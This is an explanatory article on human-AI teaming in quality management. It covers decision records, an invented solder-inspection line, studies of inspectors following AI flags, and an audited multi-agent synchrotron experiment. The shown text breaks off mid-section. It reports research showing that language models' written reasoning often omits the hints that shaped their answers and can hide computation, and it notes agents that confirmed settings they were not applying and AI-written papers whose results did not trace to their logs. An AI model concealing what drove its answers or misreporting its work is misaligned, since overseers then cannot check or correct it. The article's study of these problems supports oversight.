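# Human–AI Teaming and Opaque Decision Chains in Quality Management

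## What does quality management ask of a decision, and what changes when an AI shares it?

Quality management is how an organisation ensures that its products and services meet requirements, and finds out why when they do not. Its quality management system consists of the documented roles, processes, checks and records it uses to do this. The best-known model for such a system is ISO 9001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A companion standard, ISO 9000, defines the terms.

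ISO replaced both in 2026. BSI's *Quality management* (2026), the British edition of the vocabulary, dates from May, and the certification company DQS says the new ISO 9001 was published on 16 September. DQS expects certificates under the 2015 edition to stay valid until 30 September 2029, so auditors will work with both editions for some time. ANSI says the core framework is unchanged. LRQA, another certification company, reports stronger requirements for planning, monitoring and reviewing changes to the system. These will matter to any factory whose supplier can update its inspection software.

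### The vocabulary of a quality decision

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Glossary* of standard quality terms defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory, and a nonconformity as a failure to fulfil a requirement. If a customer's drawing requires solder over three quarters of a contact and a circuit board has it over only half, the board is nonconforming even if it works. Medicine manufacturers call a departure from procedure a deviation. "Defect" more narrowly means a failure related to the product's intended use, and the *Glossary* advises using the word with "extreme caution" because of its weight in product liability cases. Inspectors nonetheless use it for any item that should fail inspection.

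Inspection means judging conformity by observation, with measurement or testing where appropriate. Release means permission to go on to the next stage of a process. Release is a separate act of authority, though the two are easy to confuse because it can follow the inspection finding within seconds. The person with that authority can even release a product known to be nonconforming by granting a concession, usually for a limited quantity or time. In medicines manufacture, an independent quality unit holds the power to approve release.

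Quality management distinguishes three responses to a defect. Resoldering the bad joint is a correction, which fixes that board but leaves the cause in place. Finding that the oven runs cold and repairing it is a corrective action, because it removes the cause and so prevents a recurrence. Checking the oven on the neighbouring line before it has spoiled anything is a preventive action. Quality departments run the last two as one formal process, called corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

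### Owner, basis and record

ISO (2019) stresses that ISO 9001:2015 requires a documented system rather than a system of documents. The standard lets organisations decide most of what they write down, but it is more specific about records of decisions. A release record must contain evidence that the product met the acceptance criteria and be traceable to the person who authorised the release. For a nonconformity, the organisation must record the action taken, any concession, and the authority that decided on the action. It must also record the review of any production change and who approved it, and the results of any corrective action.

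So each of these decisions has a named owner, a basis and a record. The owner can stop a shipment, or explain to a customer why it wasn't stopped. The basis lets a second person check the reasoning, and the record lets them do so a year later, even if the owner has changed jobs. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015), the earlier edition of the vocabulary, lists a better ability to review, challenge and change decisions among the benefits of evidence-based decision-making. It also advises organisations to establish authority, responsibility and accountability for managing their processes. Evidence-based decision-making remains one of the seven principles in the 2026 edition, which also has a new heading for emerging technologies.

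An AI fits a little awkwardly into the 2015 requirements, under which an organisation keeps evidence that the people it relies on are competent and that its instruments are fit for purpose. A model that grades solder joints does work that a factory used to train inspectors to do, but it is also software attached to a camera, and the IAEA definition of measuring equipment includes software. Treating the model as equipment seems the natural reading. The factory must then keep evidence that the model is fit for purpose and, where no national or international measurement standard exists to calibrate against, record the basis it used instead. For a fault classifier, that basis will often be a set of boards that experienced people have graded, so the evidence still depends on human judgement, usually without a record of whose.

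### Working alongside an AI

Researchers call this kind of shared work human–AI teaming. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a US National Academies committee concerned mainly with military uses, defines a team broadly as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. This includes an inspector with a smart camera. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes the smart camera. It covers AI systems that can plan, explain themselves, reflect on their work and act on their own, and that coordinate with people towards shared goals.

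The smallest role for an AI in quality work is to advise. A person examines the item, sees the AI's suggestion and decides. An investigator who asks a language model for likely causes of a fault works this way.

When an AI inspects every item first, the person starts from its verdict and may look only at the items it flagged. Factories had a mechanical version of this long before machine learning. The American Society for Quality's *Quality Glossary* describes autonomation, in which a machine inspects each item it has made, and stops and alerts people if it detects a defect. Toyota extended the idea to its workers, who were to make no more items until someone had found and corrected the cause. A line with an AI inspector can set the flagged item aside and keep running, which is cheaper but gives nobody a reason to look for the cause.

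If the AI also makes the routine decisions, the person becomes a supervisor who handles exceptions. Engineers have studied this arrangement as supervisory control since the 1970s. The National Academies quote a description in which the human sets the overall goals, monitors whether operations are normal, and diagnoses and intervenes when they are not.

One person may also work with several AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. After a deviation in a medicines plant, one agent might gather the batch records, another classify the deviation and a third draft a revised procedure, with a quality specialist approving the result. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three uncertainties that agents bring. An agent's course of action takes shape only as it works, its fluent output can hide weak evidence,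 and the "same" agent may behave differently next month because someone has changed its model, instructions, tools or memory. Lou and colleagues analyse one person working with one agent and leave larger groups for future work. When agents work in sequence, as in the medicines plant example, the second can build on the first one's mistake before anyone has seen it.

Many organisations describe their arrangement as human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person makes or approves each decision the AI informs. The term suits an AI that advises, but where the AI checks items first, the term is accurate only for the items a person also looks at.

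### The dispute over the word "team"

Psychologists have long defined a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling an AI a teammate because the image of a perfect teammate may mislead and disappoint users. He prefers names such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person who stays in control. The National Academies committee considered his objection but kept the word "team". Its members conceded that AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates. They argued that the metaphor still helps designers consider things that a mere tool does not need, such as mutual back-up, and that the need for coordination grows as systems become more capable. They also said that calling a person and an AI a team does not make the two equal in authority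 or responsibility.

That denial removes much of the disagreement for quality management, since both sides want the human in charge. But Lou and colleagues raise a difficulty that remains whether the AI is called a "teammate" or an "appliance": an AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions, so its presence leaves open how to divide responsibility among everyone else.

The word "team" causes more problems when people read the evidence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped 419 records of research on human–AI teaming and related work in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, and read 86 of the papers in full. Of 74 that had looked like core empirical studies from the title and abstract, 36 did not qualify after a full reading. In 27 of the 86 papers, the "team" was one person and one AI, yet 14 of those used terms such as teamwork or coordination for their outcomes or claims. Only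 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output.

In a medical example from Shi and colleagues, one study had endoscopists review videos of lesions with and without AI support. Another put physicians and nurses into simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. A reviewer who pools the two under "clinical teamwork" combines evidence about taking advice with evidence about people coordinating with one another.

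Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers to show variety, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. The classifications are also uncertain, because when two coders independently classified the human arrangement in the same paper, they agreed only about half the time. This disagreement tends to support the complaint, since trained readers with the full text could not easily tell who was working with whom. For a factory, an experiment on a lone inspector and an AI can show how far that inspector relies on it, but separate evidence is needed on whether an inspector, an engineer and a manager between them would notice the AI's mistakes.

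### The board line

The board line is an invented example of an inspection line in an electronics factory, and its figures are also invented. Each day, 10,000 circuit boards pass through it, of which 100 are defective. A camera photographs each board, and a model from an outside supplier uses the picture to score how likely a fault is. An engineer at the factory has set a threshold, and the software flags every board that scores above it. An operator examines the flagged boards and either confirms the fault or overrides the AI. At the end of the day, a quality manager releases the boards.

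The AI flags 95% of the defective boards, which is its detection rate, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 sound ones.

| | AI flags | AI passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective boards | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound boards | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All boards | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The AI classifies 98% of the boards correctly, yet two out of three of its flags are false alarms. Both figures come from the same table, and both can be true because sound boards outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. The operator therefore spends most of the shift checking good boards that the AI has flagged. Rechecking the boards the AI passed would turn up about one defective board in 1,900.

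If nobody checks the boards the AI did not flag, the 5 defective ones among them become escapes, defective items that get past every check. If the operator also wrongly clears 5 of the 95 defective boards the AI did flag, the escapes double to 10. The engineer can reduce escapes by lowering the threshold, but the operator will then have more false alarms to sort.

Suppose one of the 5 boards fails in a customer's machine, and the customer asks who decided that it was good. The manager signed the release without seeing the board, and the operator never saw it because the AI had not flagged it. The engineer had chosen the threshold weeks earlier for all boards, and the supplier had trained the model before this board existed. The camera, model, threshold, operator and manager form the decision chain, which is the sequence of data, models, settings, people and approvals that produced the decision.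 The chain is opaque if the people who must answer for the decision cannot reconstruct what happened or why. Causes can range from a missing log to a model whose workings nobody can follow.

The customer's complaint raises two separate problems: whether the line catches bad boards, which depends on detection rates, thresholds and how carefully people look, and whether anyone at the factory can explain why one got through. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose the supplier sends a better model, which finds 99 of the 100 defective boards, but nobody records the date of the switch or the threshold in force. The number of bad boards shipped falls from 5 to 1, but the factory cannot explain the remaining one. With the old model and careful records, the factory would still have shipped 5 bad boards, but the manager could show the picture, the score, the threshold and the name of the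 engineer who set it.

A log alone does not solve the second problem either. As Shi and colleagues point out, a stored AI output creates accountability only when it reaches someone who can question, correct or justify the decision. On the board line, that person is presumably the quality manager, who releases some 9,900 boards with one signature.

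## Why are some AI decision chains hard to trace, and which records help?

A factory that cannot answer a customer's question about an AI-assisted decision may lack traceability, explainability or reproducibility, and the remedy depends on which one is missing. Traceability means being able to reconstruct from records what happened, who or what did it, and which inputs and versions were used. Explainability means being able to say why a model gave a particular output. Reproducibility means being able to repeat a step and get the same result.

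Suppose the board that failed in the customer's machine had a contact only half covered with solder. The model gave the picture of the board a fault score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50, so the software passed the board. The factory kept the picture, the score, the threshold and the model's version number. These records make the decision traceable, but it isn't explainable if nobody can say why the model scored that picture at 0.31.

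Suppose the factory's software had instead used a simple rule, flagging any contact less than three-quarters covered with solder. Everyone on the line could explain that rule, but nobody could trace why this board passed if the software deleted its measurements every night and someone had loosened the limit in the spring without noting the date.

Reproducing a decision does not prove that it was right. If a model wrongly scores a stored picture at 0.31, an engineer can rerun it a hundred times and get the same wrong score. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that fixed versions, inputs and settings make a tool's output repeatable, but that repeatability is not validation. Even with a perfect record, nobody can repeat a decision if the supplier has since withdrawn the model.

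### What hides a decision, and what to record

The best-known obstacle is the model itself. Early AI systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, followed written rules and could list the ones they had applied. The National Academies contrast such systems with deep learning systems, whose workings are hard for people to understand and just as hard for machines to inspect. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are made of simple calculating units called neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons. An engineer with access to the network can read every connection strength without knowing what any of them is for.

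Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first looked for one neuron per concept, then found concepts spread over combinations of neurons, and then found that different teams had drawn different maps of the same model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that much of the difficulty of interpreting models came from poor tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He estimates roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, though thezvi's *I Can See Everything* warns against comparing that directly with the 1.7% he had managed in 2023. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does will add up to a complete picture.

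A factory can't wait for that argument to end, and researchers are unlikely to map its solder model next, but it can record how the model behaves. Before installing a version of the model, it can test that exact version on boards whose condition it knows and keep the results for each type of fault. It can also keep the original pictures. An engineer who suspects that a shadow lowered the score can then brighten that part of the picture and see whether the score changes. This is a more direct test than a heatmap, an image that marks the areas thought to have influenced the model.

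Some AI decisions are hard to trace because the supplier knows what the training data contained but won't disclose it. Suppose nearly all the training pictures showed solder containing lead, which usually looks shinier than lead-free solder. The model may then do badly on a factory's lead-free boards, and the factory won't be able to find the reason in its own logs. A useful record is a signed statement from the supplier listing the types of board, solder, camera and fault in the training set, roughly how many pictures of each it contained, and who graded them. The supplier can provide this without sharing any of the pictures.

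If the supplier refuses, Tan's framework suggests a fallback. The organisation declares which inputs are valid for each unit of work, and any guarantee holds only for those inputs. A supplier that keeps its data secret may still agree to state in writing that the model is for lead-free boards up to a certain size, photographed with a certain camera. The factory can then send everything else to a person. The declaration helps establish whether the factory used the model outside its declared limits, though it does not reveal what the model learned.

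Versions and thresholds are the easiest gaps in a record to fill, but even careful people leave them out. The acknowledgements of *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) name four AI models that helped with the writing and code, but also state, "Application versions were not recorded." In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), the table of software settings gives the reasoning effort for the first of three experiments as "not logged". For the third, it lists software versions 2.1.224 to 2.1.226, so a single version number would have been wrong for part of the experiment.

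On the board line, the software should record the version and threshold beside every score. A monthly note of the current settings is not enough, because a board that later fails may have passed an hour before or after a change. Change control, which requires someone to assess and approve a change before use, adds a record of who changed the threshold, when and why.

Some systems give different outputs for identical inputs. An image classifier will usually return the same score for the same file on the same computer, although a new photo of the same board is a different input because the light and position change slightly. Language models generally choose each piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Users can often reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, or repeat a particular run by fixing the seed, the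 number that starts the random draws.

Not every supplier lets users set a model's temperature. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the researchers ran their own models at a set temperature and with a fixed seed. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, did not accept the temperature setting or two related ones, so they had to use Anthropic's defaults, and they recorded the dates of their queries.

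A medicines plant that uses such a model to classify deviations therefore can't rely on reproducing a classification later. It has to keep the original output, the full instructions, the attached documents, the model's identifier, the date and any settings it could control. If a specialist asked three times and used the third answer, the record must include all three. Otherwise an auditor would see one classification and not know that the model had given two others.

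When agents pass work to one another, as in the medicines plant, they can also pass on mistakes. If the agent that gathers batch records misses a temperature log, the next agent may classify the deviation as minor, which is reasonable given the file it received. To find the fault, an investigator needs every message between the agents, with its sender, time and attachments, and a link from each conclusion to the evidence behind it.

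Luthra and colleagues cite two studies of AI systems that do science. In one, Luo and colleagues found that failures were often hard to detect from the finished manuscript alone, and that full logs and code made auditing substantially more effective. In the other, Kim and colleagues found that most papers written by AI agents on open research problems reported results that did not trace back to the logs. Even with logs, software still struggles to identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step.

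Finally, a human approval may be only a click. The click shows who approved and when, but an operator who sorts 293 flagged boards with two buttons leaves 293 entries without reasons. Nobody can reliably add the reasons afterwards. According to Luthra and colleagues, Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct decisions from microscope event records and could not fully recover why people had made them.

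The operator therefore has to give the reason at the time, and it should refer to something another person can check, such as "flux residue at contact 14, solder complete underneath". If operators had to write a sentence for all 293 boards, they would probably just write "OK" each time. A factory might get better answers by asking for reasons only for overrides and for scores close to the threshold. Even a good reason has a limited role because, as Tan says, a person's recorded acceptance gives a decision authority without making it correct.

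### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A plant could file these steps with the classification to record a reason for every decision, but they may not be what produced the answer.

A shift supervisor might write "probably minor" in a deviation report. The model might then classify the deviation as minor and give four sensible reasons, none of which is the supervisor's note. A reviewer can't tell from those reasons whether the note determined the classification or made no difference.

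*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how the prompt influences the answer. In faithful reasoning, the influence passes through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also influence the answer directly, and the steps may look plausible and agree with the answer without having led to it.

Researchers plant hints in prompts to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer into the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, often where they would otherwise have answered differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned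 hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning.

The large gap between the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the result depends heavily on the hint and the counting method. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Still, even by the best of these figures, about four in ten influences go unmentioned, which is too many for a quality record.

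The mismatch appears in simple tasks as well. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when they asked how it got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think the design of these models partly explains the mismatch. A model makes many calculations in parallel, while a written account can describe only one line of calculation at a time. The model may also have several routes to the same answer, so deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. They acknowledge that most of the evidence about these mechanisms comes from smaller models.

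Perhaps a skilled reader could at least pick out the steps that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by stopping a model after each step of its reasoning, letting it continue 50 times from that point, and counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to that proportion:

*importance of a step = probability of the original answer after the step − probability before it*

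In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second, which looked similar, uncovered a sign error in the position of one point and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in their main test set qualified. They then asked other language models to find those steps from the text. The best off-the-shelf model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained models did much better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but they still reached only 10–20% of the maximum on reasoning that ended in a right one. The figures won't carry over directly to a deviation report, because the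 study used small models solving mathematics problems and AI models as readers, but a human specialist would have the same text to work from.

In another test, closer to the supervisor's note, Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral judgement questions, with and without a cue towards one answer. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases the cue seems to have fixed the answer before the reasoning began.

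Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that some leading models can do computation that leaves no readable trace in their output, with accuracy gains of up to 13 percentage points on artificial tasks. Customers often don't receive the full chain of thought either. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the standard interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI return only a short summary of it, so a plant can log only that summary.

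There are still reasonable grounds for keeping the stated reasoning. On hard problems, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer. Monitoring systems can also detect signs of misbehaviour even when the account is incomplete. And if the model cites a temperature excursion on page 12 of the batch record, a specialist can read that page to check whether the classification is right. This is often what the plant most needs to know, though it does not establish how the model reached the classification. Barez and colleagues accept these uses but object to treating the text as an explanation without further checks. In their survey of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, which another AI model classified, 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning.

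The plant can test whether the note "probably minor" affected the classification by deleting it and asking the model again, several times because the answers vary. If the classification changes, the note mattered, whatever four reasons the model gave. The record should include the model's stated reasoning as part of its output, and the field for the reason behind the decision should hold the specialist's own reason.

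### An audited team at an X-ray source

Luthra and colleagues had a rare chance to study a human–AI team through a nearly complete log. One scientist and a group of AI agents mapped how tiny crystals and rods pack together in thin films. They used a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. An agent called the Team Lead took the scientist's instructions and divided up the work among four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. Their three experiments took more than 50 active hours in total.

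The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. Afterwards, an audit program built on another AI model searched the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. For each correction, it tried to identify the message that introduced the error, the participant who first noticed the error and the participant who reported the fix. A proposed link between messages counted only if it passed at least two of three separate AI checks.

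| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrections found | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Involved two or more participants | 53 (61%) | 110 (68%) | 85 (59%) |
| Specialist agents' errors caught by the human | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| Team Lead's errors caught by the human | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
| All agents' errors caught by the human | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |

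At least two participants were involved in making, catching or fixing the error in 59–68% of corrections. One participant did all three in only 7–13% of cases. A log that named only the author of the final version would have omitted most of this. The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught most of them.

The audit counts only errors that somebody caught, so the human's shares are not detection rates. They are also weak evidence of how hard the scientist was looking. In the second experiment, the Team Lead had a much smaller context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), and the software had to condense its earlier conversation 21 times. The specialists caught 43 of the Team Lead's 73 errors in that session, many of them wrong statements about the specialists' own programs. The human's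 share may have been lower partly because the agents caught errors first.

The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the Team Lead confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The program was not applying the setting, and a specialist agent corrected the code. A factory that records the threshold from the settings page could make the same mistake, so it should log the threshold that the software actually used for each board.

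Even with a full set of messages, the audit found no message introducing the error for 36 of the 392 corrections. It could not link 206 of the 1,633 decisions, about one in eight, to any idea or evidence. Any finding that an agent had caught its own mistake was an inference from the messages, made without access to the agent's internal reasoning.

Because an AI did the audit, its results needed outside checks. Two models from a different company confirmed 84% and 79% of the correction histories, and a human checker confirmed 18 of a sample of 21. Among the histories that both models confirmed, 58–70% of corrections involved two or more participants, so that finding looks fairly solid for these sessions. The human checker confirmed only 8 of 13 decision histories, so the audit is less reliable about who decided what. The sessions involved only one scientist, one instrument and one agent system,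 so it is too early to expect similar percentages in a factory.

### A complete record for one board

On the board line, suppose the AI flags a board and the operator overrides it. A complete record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Board | Serial number 04127, design revision C |
| Requirement | Solder over at least three quarters of every contact; customer drawing, revision 4 |
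| Picture | Original file and its digital fingerprint; camera 2; 11 June, 10:42:07 |
| Model | Supplier's version 3.2.1, installed 2 June; fingerprint of the installed file; change approval 118 |
| Evidence of fitness | Test of version 3.2.1 on 2,000 boards, with results for each fault type; names of the two inspectors who graded them |
| Declared limits | Lead-free boards up to 200 mm wide; this board is within them |
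| Output | Fault score 0.62; suspected fault at contact 14 |
| Threshold used | 0.50, as applied to this board; set by the process engineer on 3 June to reduce escapes |
| AI result | Flagged |
| If the picture or score is missing | Send the board to the operator |
| Operator's view | Enlarged picture and the AI's flag; did not handle the board |
| Operator's decision | Override, board accepted; operator's name; opened 10:43:10, decided 10:43:31 |
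| Operator's reason | "Flux residue at contact 14, solder complete underneath" |
| Release | Quality manager's name, 18:05; released with the day's other boards on the basis of the daily summary; did not view this board |
| Later corrections | None; any correction keeps the original entry and adds a name, time and reason |

Software can fill in most of these fields, so they take up nobody's time. The row for a missing picture or score follows Tan's rule that insufficient evidence should lead to rejection, a declared fallback or a decision by an authorised person, and never to acceptance by default. The release entry deliberately states in plain terms what the manager did not see. For the 9,707 boards a day that the AI passes, the operator's fields should likewise read "no person viewed this board", since a blank could also mean someone forgot to fill it in.

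If board 04127 later fails, an investigator can start from the recorded picture and names. But the record can't show why the model gave a score of 0.62 rather than 0.40, or whether the supplier's training pictures included flux residue, unless the supplier discloses it. It also doesn't prove that the score measures what the customer asked for. The drawing sets a limit on solder coverage, while the model estimates how much a picture resembles pictures of faulty boards. Tan argues that translating a written requirement into something a machine can check needs its own proof, and that approving the translation does not make it accurate.

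The operator's reason is also a self-report. The operator had the picture on screen for twenty-one seconds, and may have looked carefully at contact 14 or only glanced at it and entered a familiar phrase. But a second inspector can check the picture for flux residue at contact 14. If the picture is ambiguous, someone has to examine the board, which by then may be inside a customer's machine.

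## Do people still catch errors after an AI has checked first?

Suppose two inspectors each find 70% of defects, and neither influences the other. Of 100 defects, the first finds 70 and the second finds 21 of the remaining 30, so together they find 91. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives this calculation as the theoretical case for double checks in places such as hospitals and airports. A third independent inspector would bring the total to 97.3%.

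The gain depends entirely on how well the second inspector does on the defects that the first one missed:

*share found by the pair = first inspector's detection rate + (share the first inspector missed × second inspector's detection rate on those misses)*

The second inspector's overall detection rate can look acceptable even when they find few of the defects the first inspector missed. If the first inspector finds 70 of 100 defects, and the second finds 55 of those 70 and 15 of the other 30, the second inspector's detection rate is also 70%, but the pair finds only 85 defects. If the second inspector finds 9 of the 30, the pair finds 79, and if they find none of the 30, the second check adds nothing.

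Inspectors can miss the same defects because some defects are hard to see. A crack too faint for one person is probably too faint for the next. The first check can also change how the second person works, and most of the experiments below are about this second effect.

Real circuit-board lines commonly work like the board line, with a person examining only what the machine flags. According to *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), boards that pass machine inspection straight after soldering move on to the next process step. A factory that wants someone to find the defects the machine misses has to pay for a person to inspect those boards too.

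### A robot that missed five defects

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested what such a second look might achieve. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Participants had to move a small window over each blurred image with the mouse to see it clearly, so the software could record how much of the board they searched and for how long.

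One group worked alone. The other group believed a robotic arm had inspected the boards first, and saw its red marks on the images. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, or 94.8%, almost exactly the AI's detection rate on the board line. It marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people following the robot found 3.3. People following the robot still caught most of its mistakes, but they missed 34% of them, about double the 16% that people working alone missed.

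Cymek and colleagues had expected social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In older experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope when others were pulling too. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. Someone who rechecks a reliable robot's work is in a similar position.

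Yet the groups did not differ on measures of effort. Both searched about 90% of the image area and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Afterwards, both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that people following the robot kept searching as a routine but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with pilots who looked at a cockpit display but did not notice that the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

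That explanation is plausible, although the experiment did not measure attention directly. If it is right, a long viewing time in a factory's log is poor evidence of a careful check. The twenty-one seconds recorded for board 04127 is longer than either group in the experiment averaged per image.

The result is also statistically fragile because each person had only five chances to show a difference. The reported p-value of 0.029 is below the usual limit of 0.05, but it appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, based on the reported test statistic. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

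The experiment differed from factory work. The participants were students in their twenties, and the researchers excluded one who regularly worked with electronics. The robot was fake and only moved a webcam over some boards while the software displayed marks prepared in advance. It made all its mistakes after a long run of perfect work, when people had the most reason to trust it. An inspection system that missed a defect every hour might keep people more alert. But people in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, so Cymek and colleagues think loafing may be stronger in ordinary work.

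The five missed defects were not unusually hard to find, either. People working alone found 84% of them, compared with about 80% of all the defects in the experiment. A real model is more likely to miss joints that are in shadow or look almost normal, and an operator working from the same picture will find those difficult too.

### Second inspectors with and without the first one's marks

In the robot experiment, the people who believed they had a partner also saw the partner's marks. Cymek's 2024 study separates these two conditions, although all its inspectors were human. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others worked as the first or second member of a pair.

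In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors knew they had a partner but saw none of the partner's results. The measures showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, while pairs together found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had set. Cymek had scripted these marks. They were all correct for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. The table gives the main results.

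| | Worked alone | First inspector | Second inspector, saw marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time per image | 7.6 s | 8.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Found of the nine unmarked targets | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Loafing means doing less than one would do alone. The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first inspectors, but the differences between the second inspectors and people working alone, in time and in targets found, were too small to rule out chance. The second inspectors did raise significantly fewer false alarms than people working alone, so seeing the marks apparently made them more reluctant to add their own.

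In the second experiment, the pairs again outperformed individuals, finding 67% of the nine targets compared with 36%. They also raised more false alarms, about 4.3 per session compared with 1.6. These pairs existed only in the analysis, which combined the finds of a first and a second inspector who had never exchanged results, so the 67% is an estimate of what a real pair would achieve.

The robot experiment found fewer detections without any drop in effort, while this one found no reliable drop in detections. Workload may be one reason for such differences. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people did three tasks in parallel, one of them a quality check. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone and missed more, although the pairs still did better than individuals. An operator who rechecks boards while answering machine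 alarms works in conditions closer to that experiment than to a quiet session with one task.

### Following the AI's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, such as confirming a false flag because the AI raised it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a bad joint because the AI did not flag it. Automation bias can affect someone who works alone with a tool and has no sense of sharing the task, whereas social loafing can occur even if someone never sees their partner's results.

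Recent experiments have found fairly modest rates of commission errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

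*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, than to accept incorrect advice.

For the boards that the AI flags, algorithm aversion is more dangerous than trusting the AI too much, because rejecting a correct flag lets a bad board through, while accepting a false one sends a good board for needless repair. Two out of three flags on the board line are false, so the operator has good reason to get used to overriding them. The study covers only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about the boards the AI passes.

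People also seem less inclined to correct an AI when a correction takes effort. On this point, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked online workers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that was correct "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared all the figures themselves. Each person checked ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

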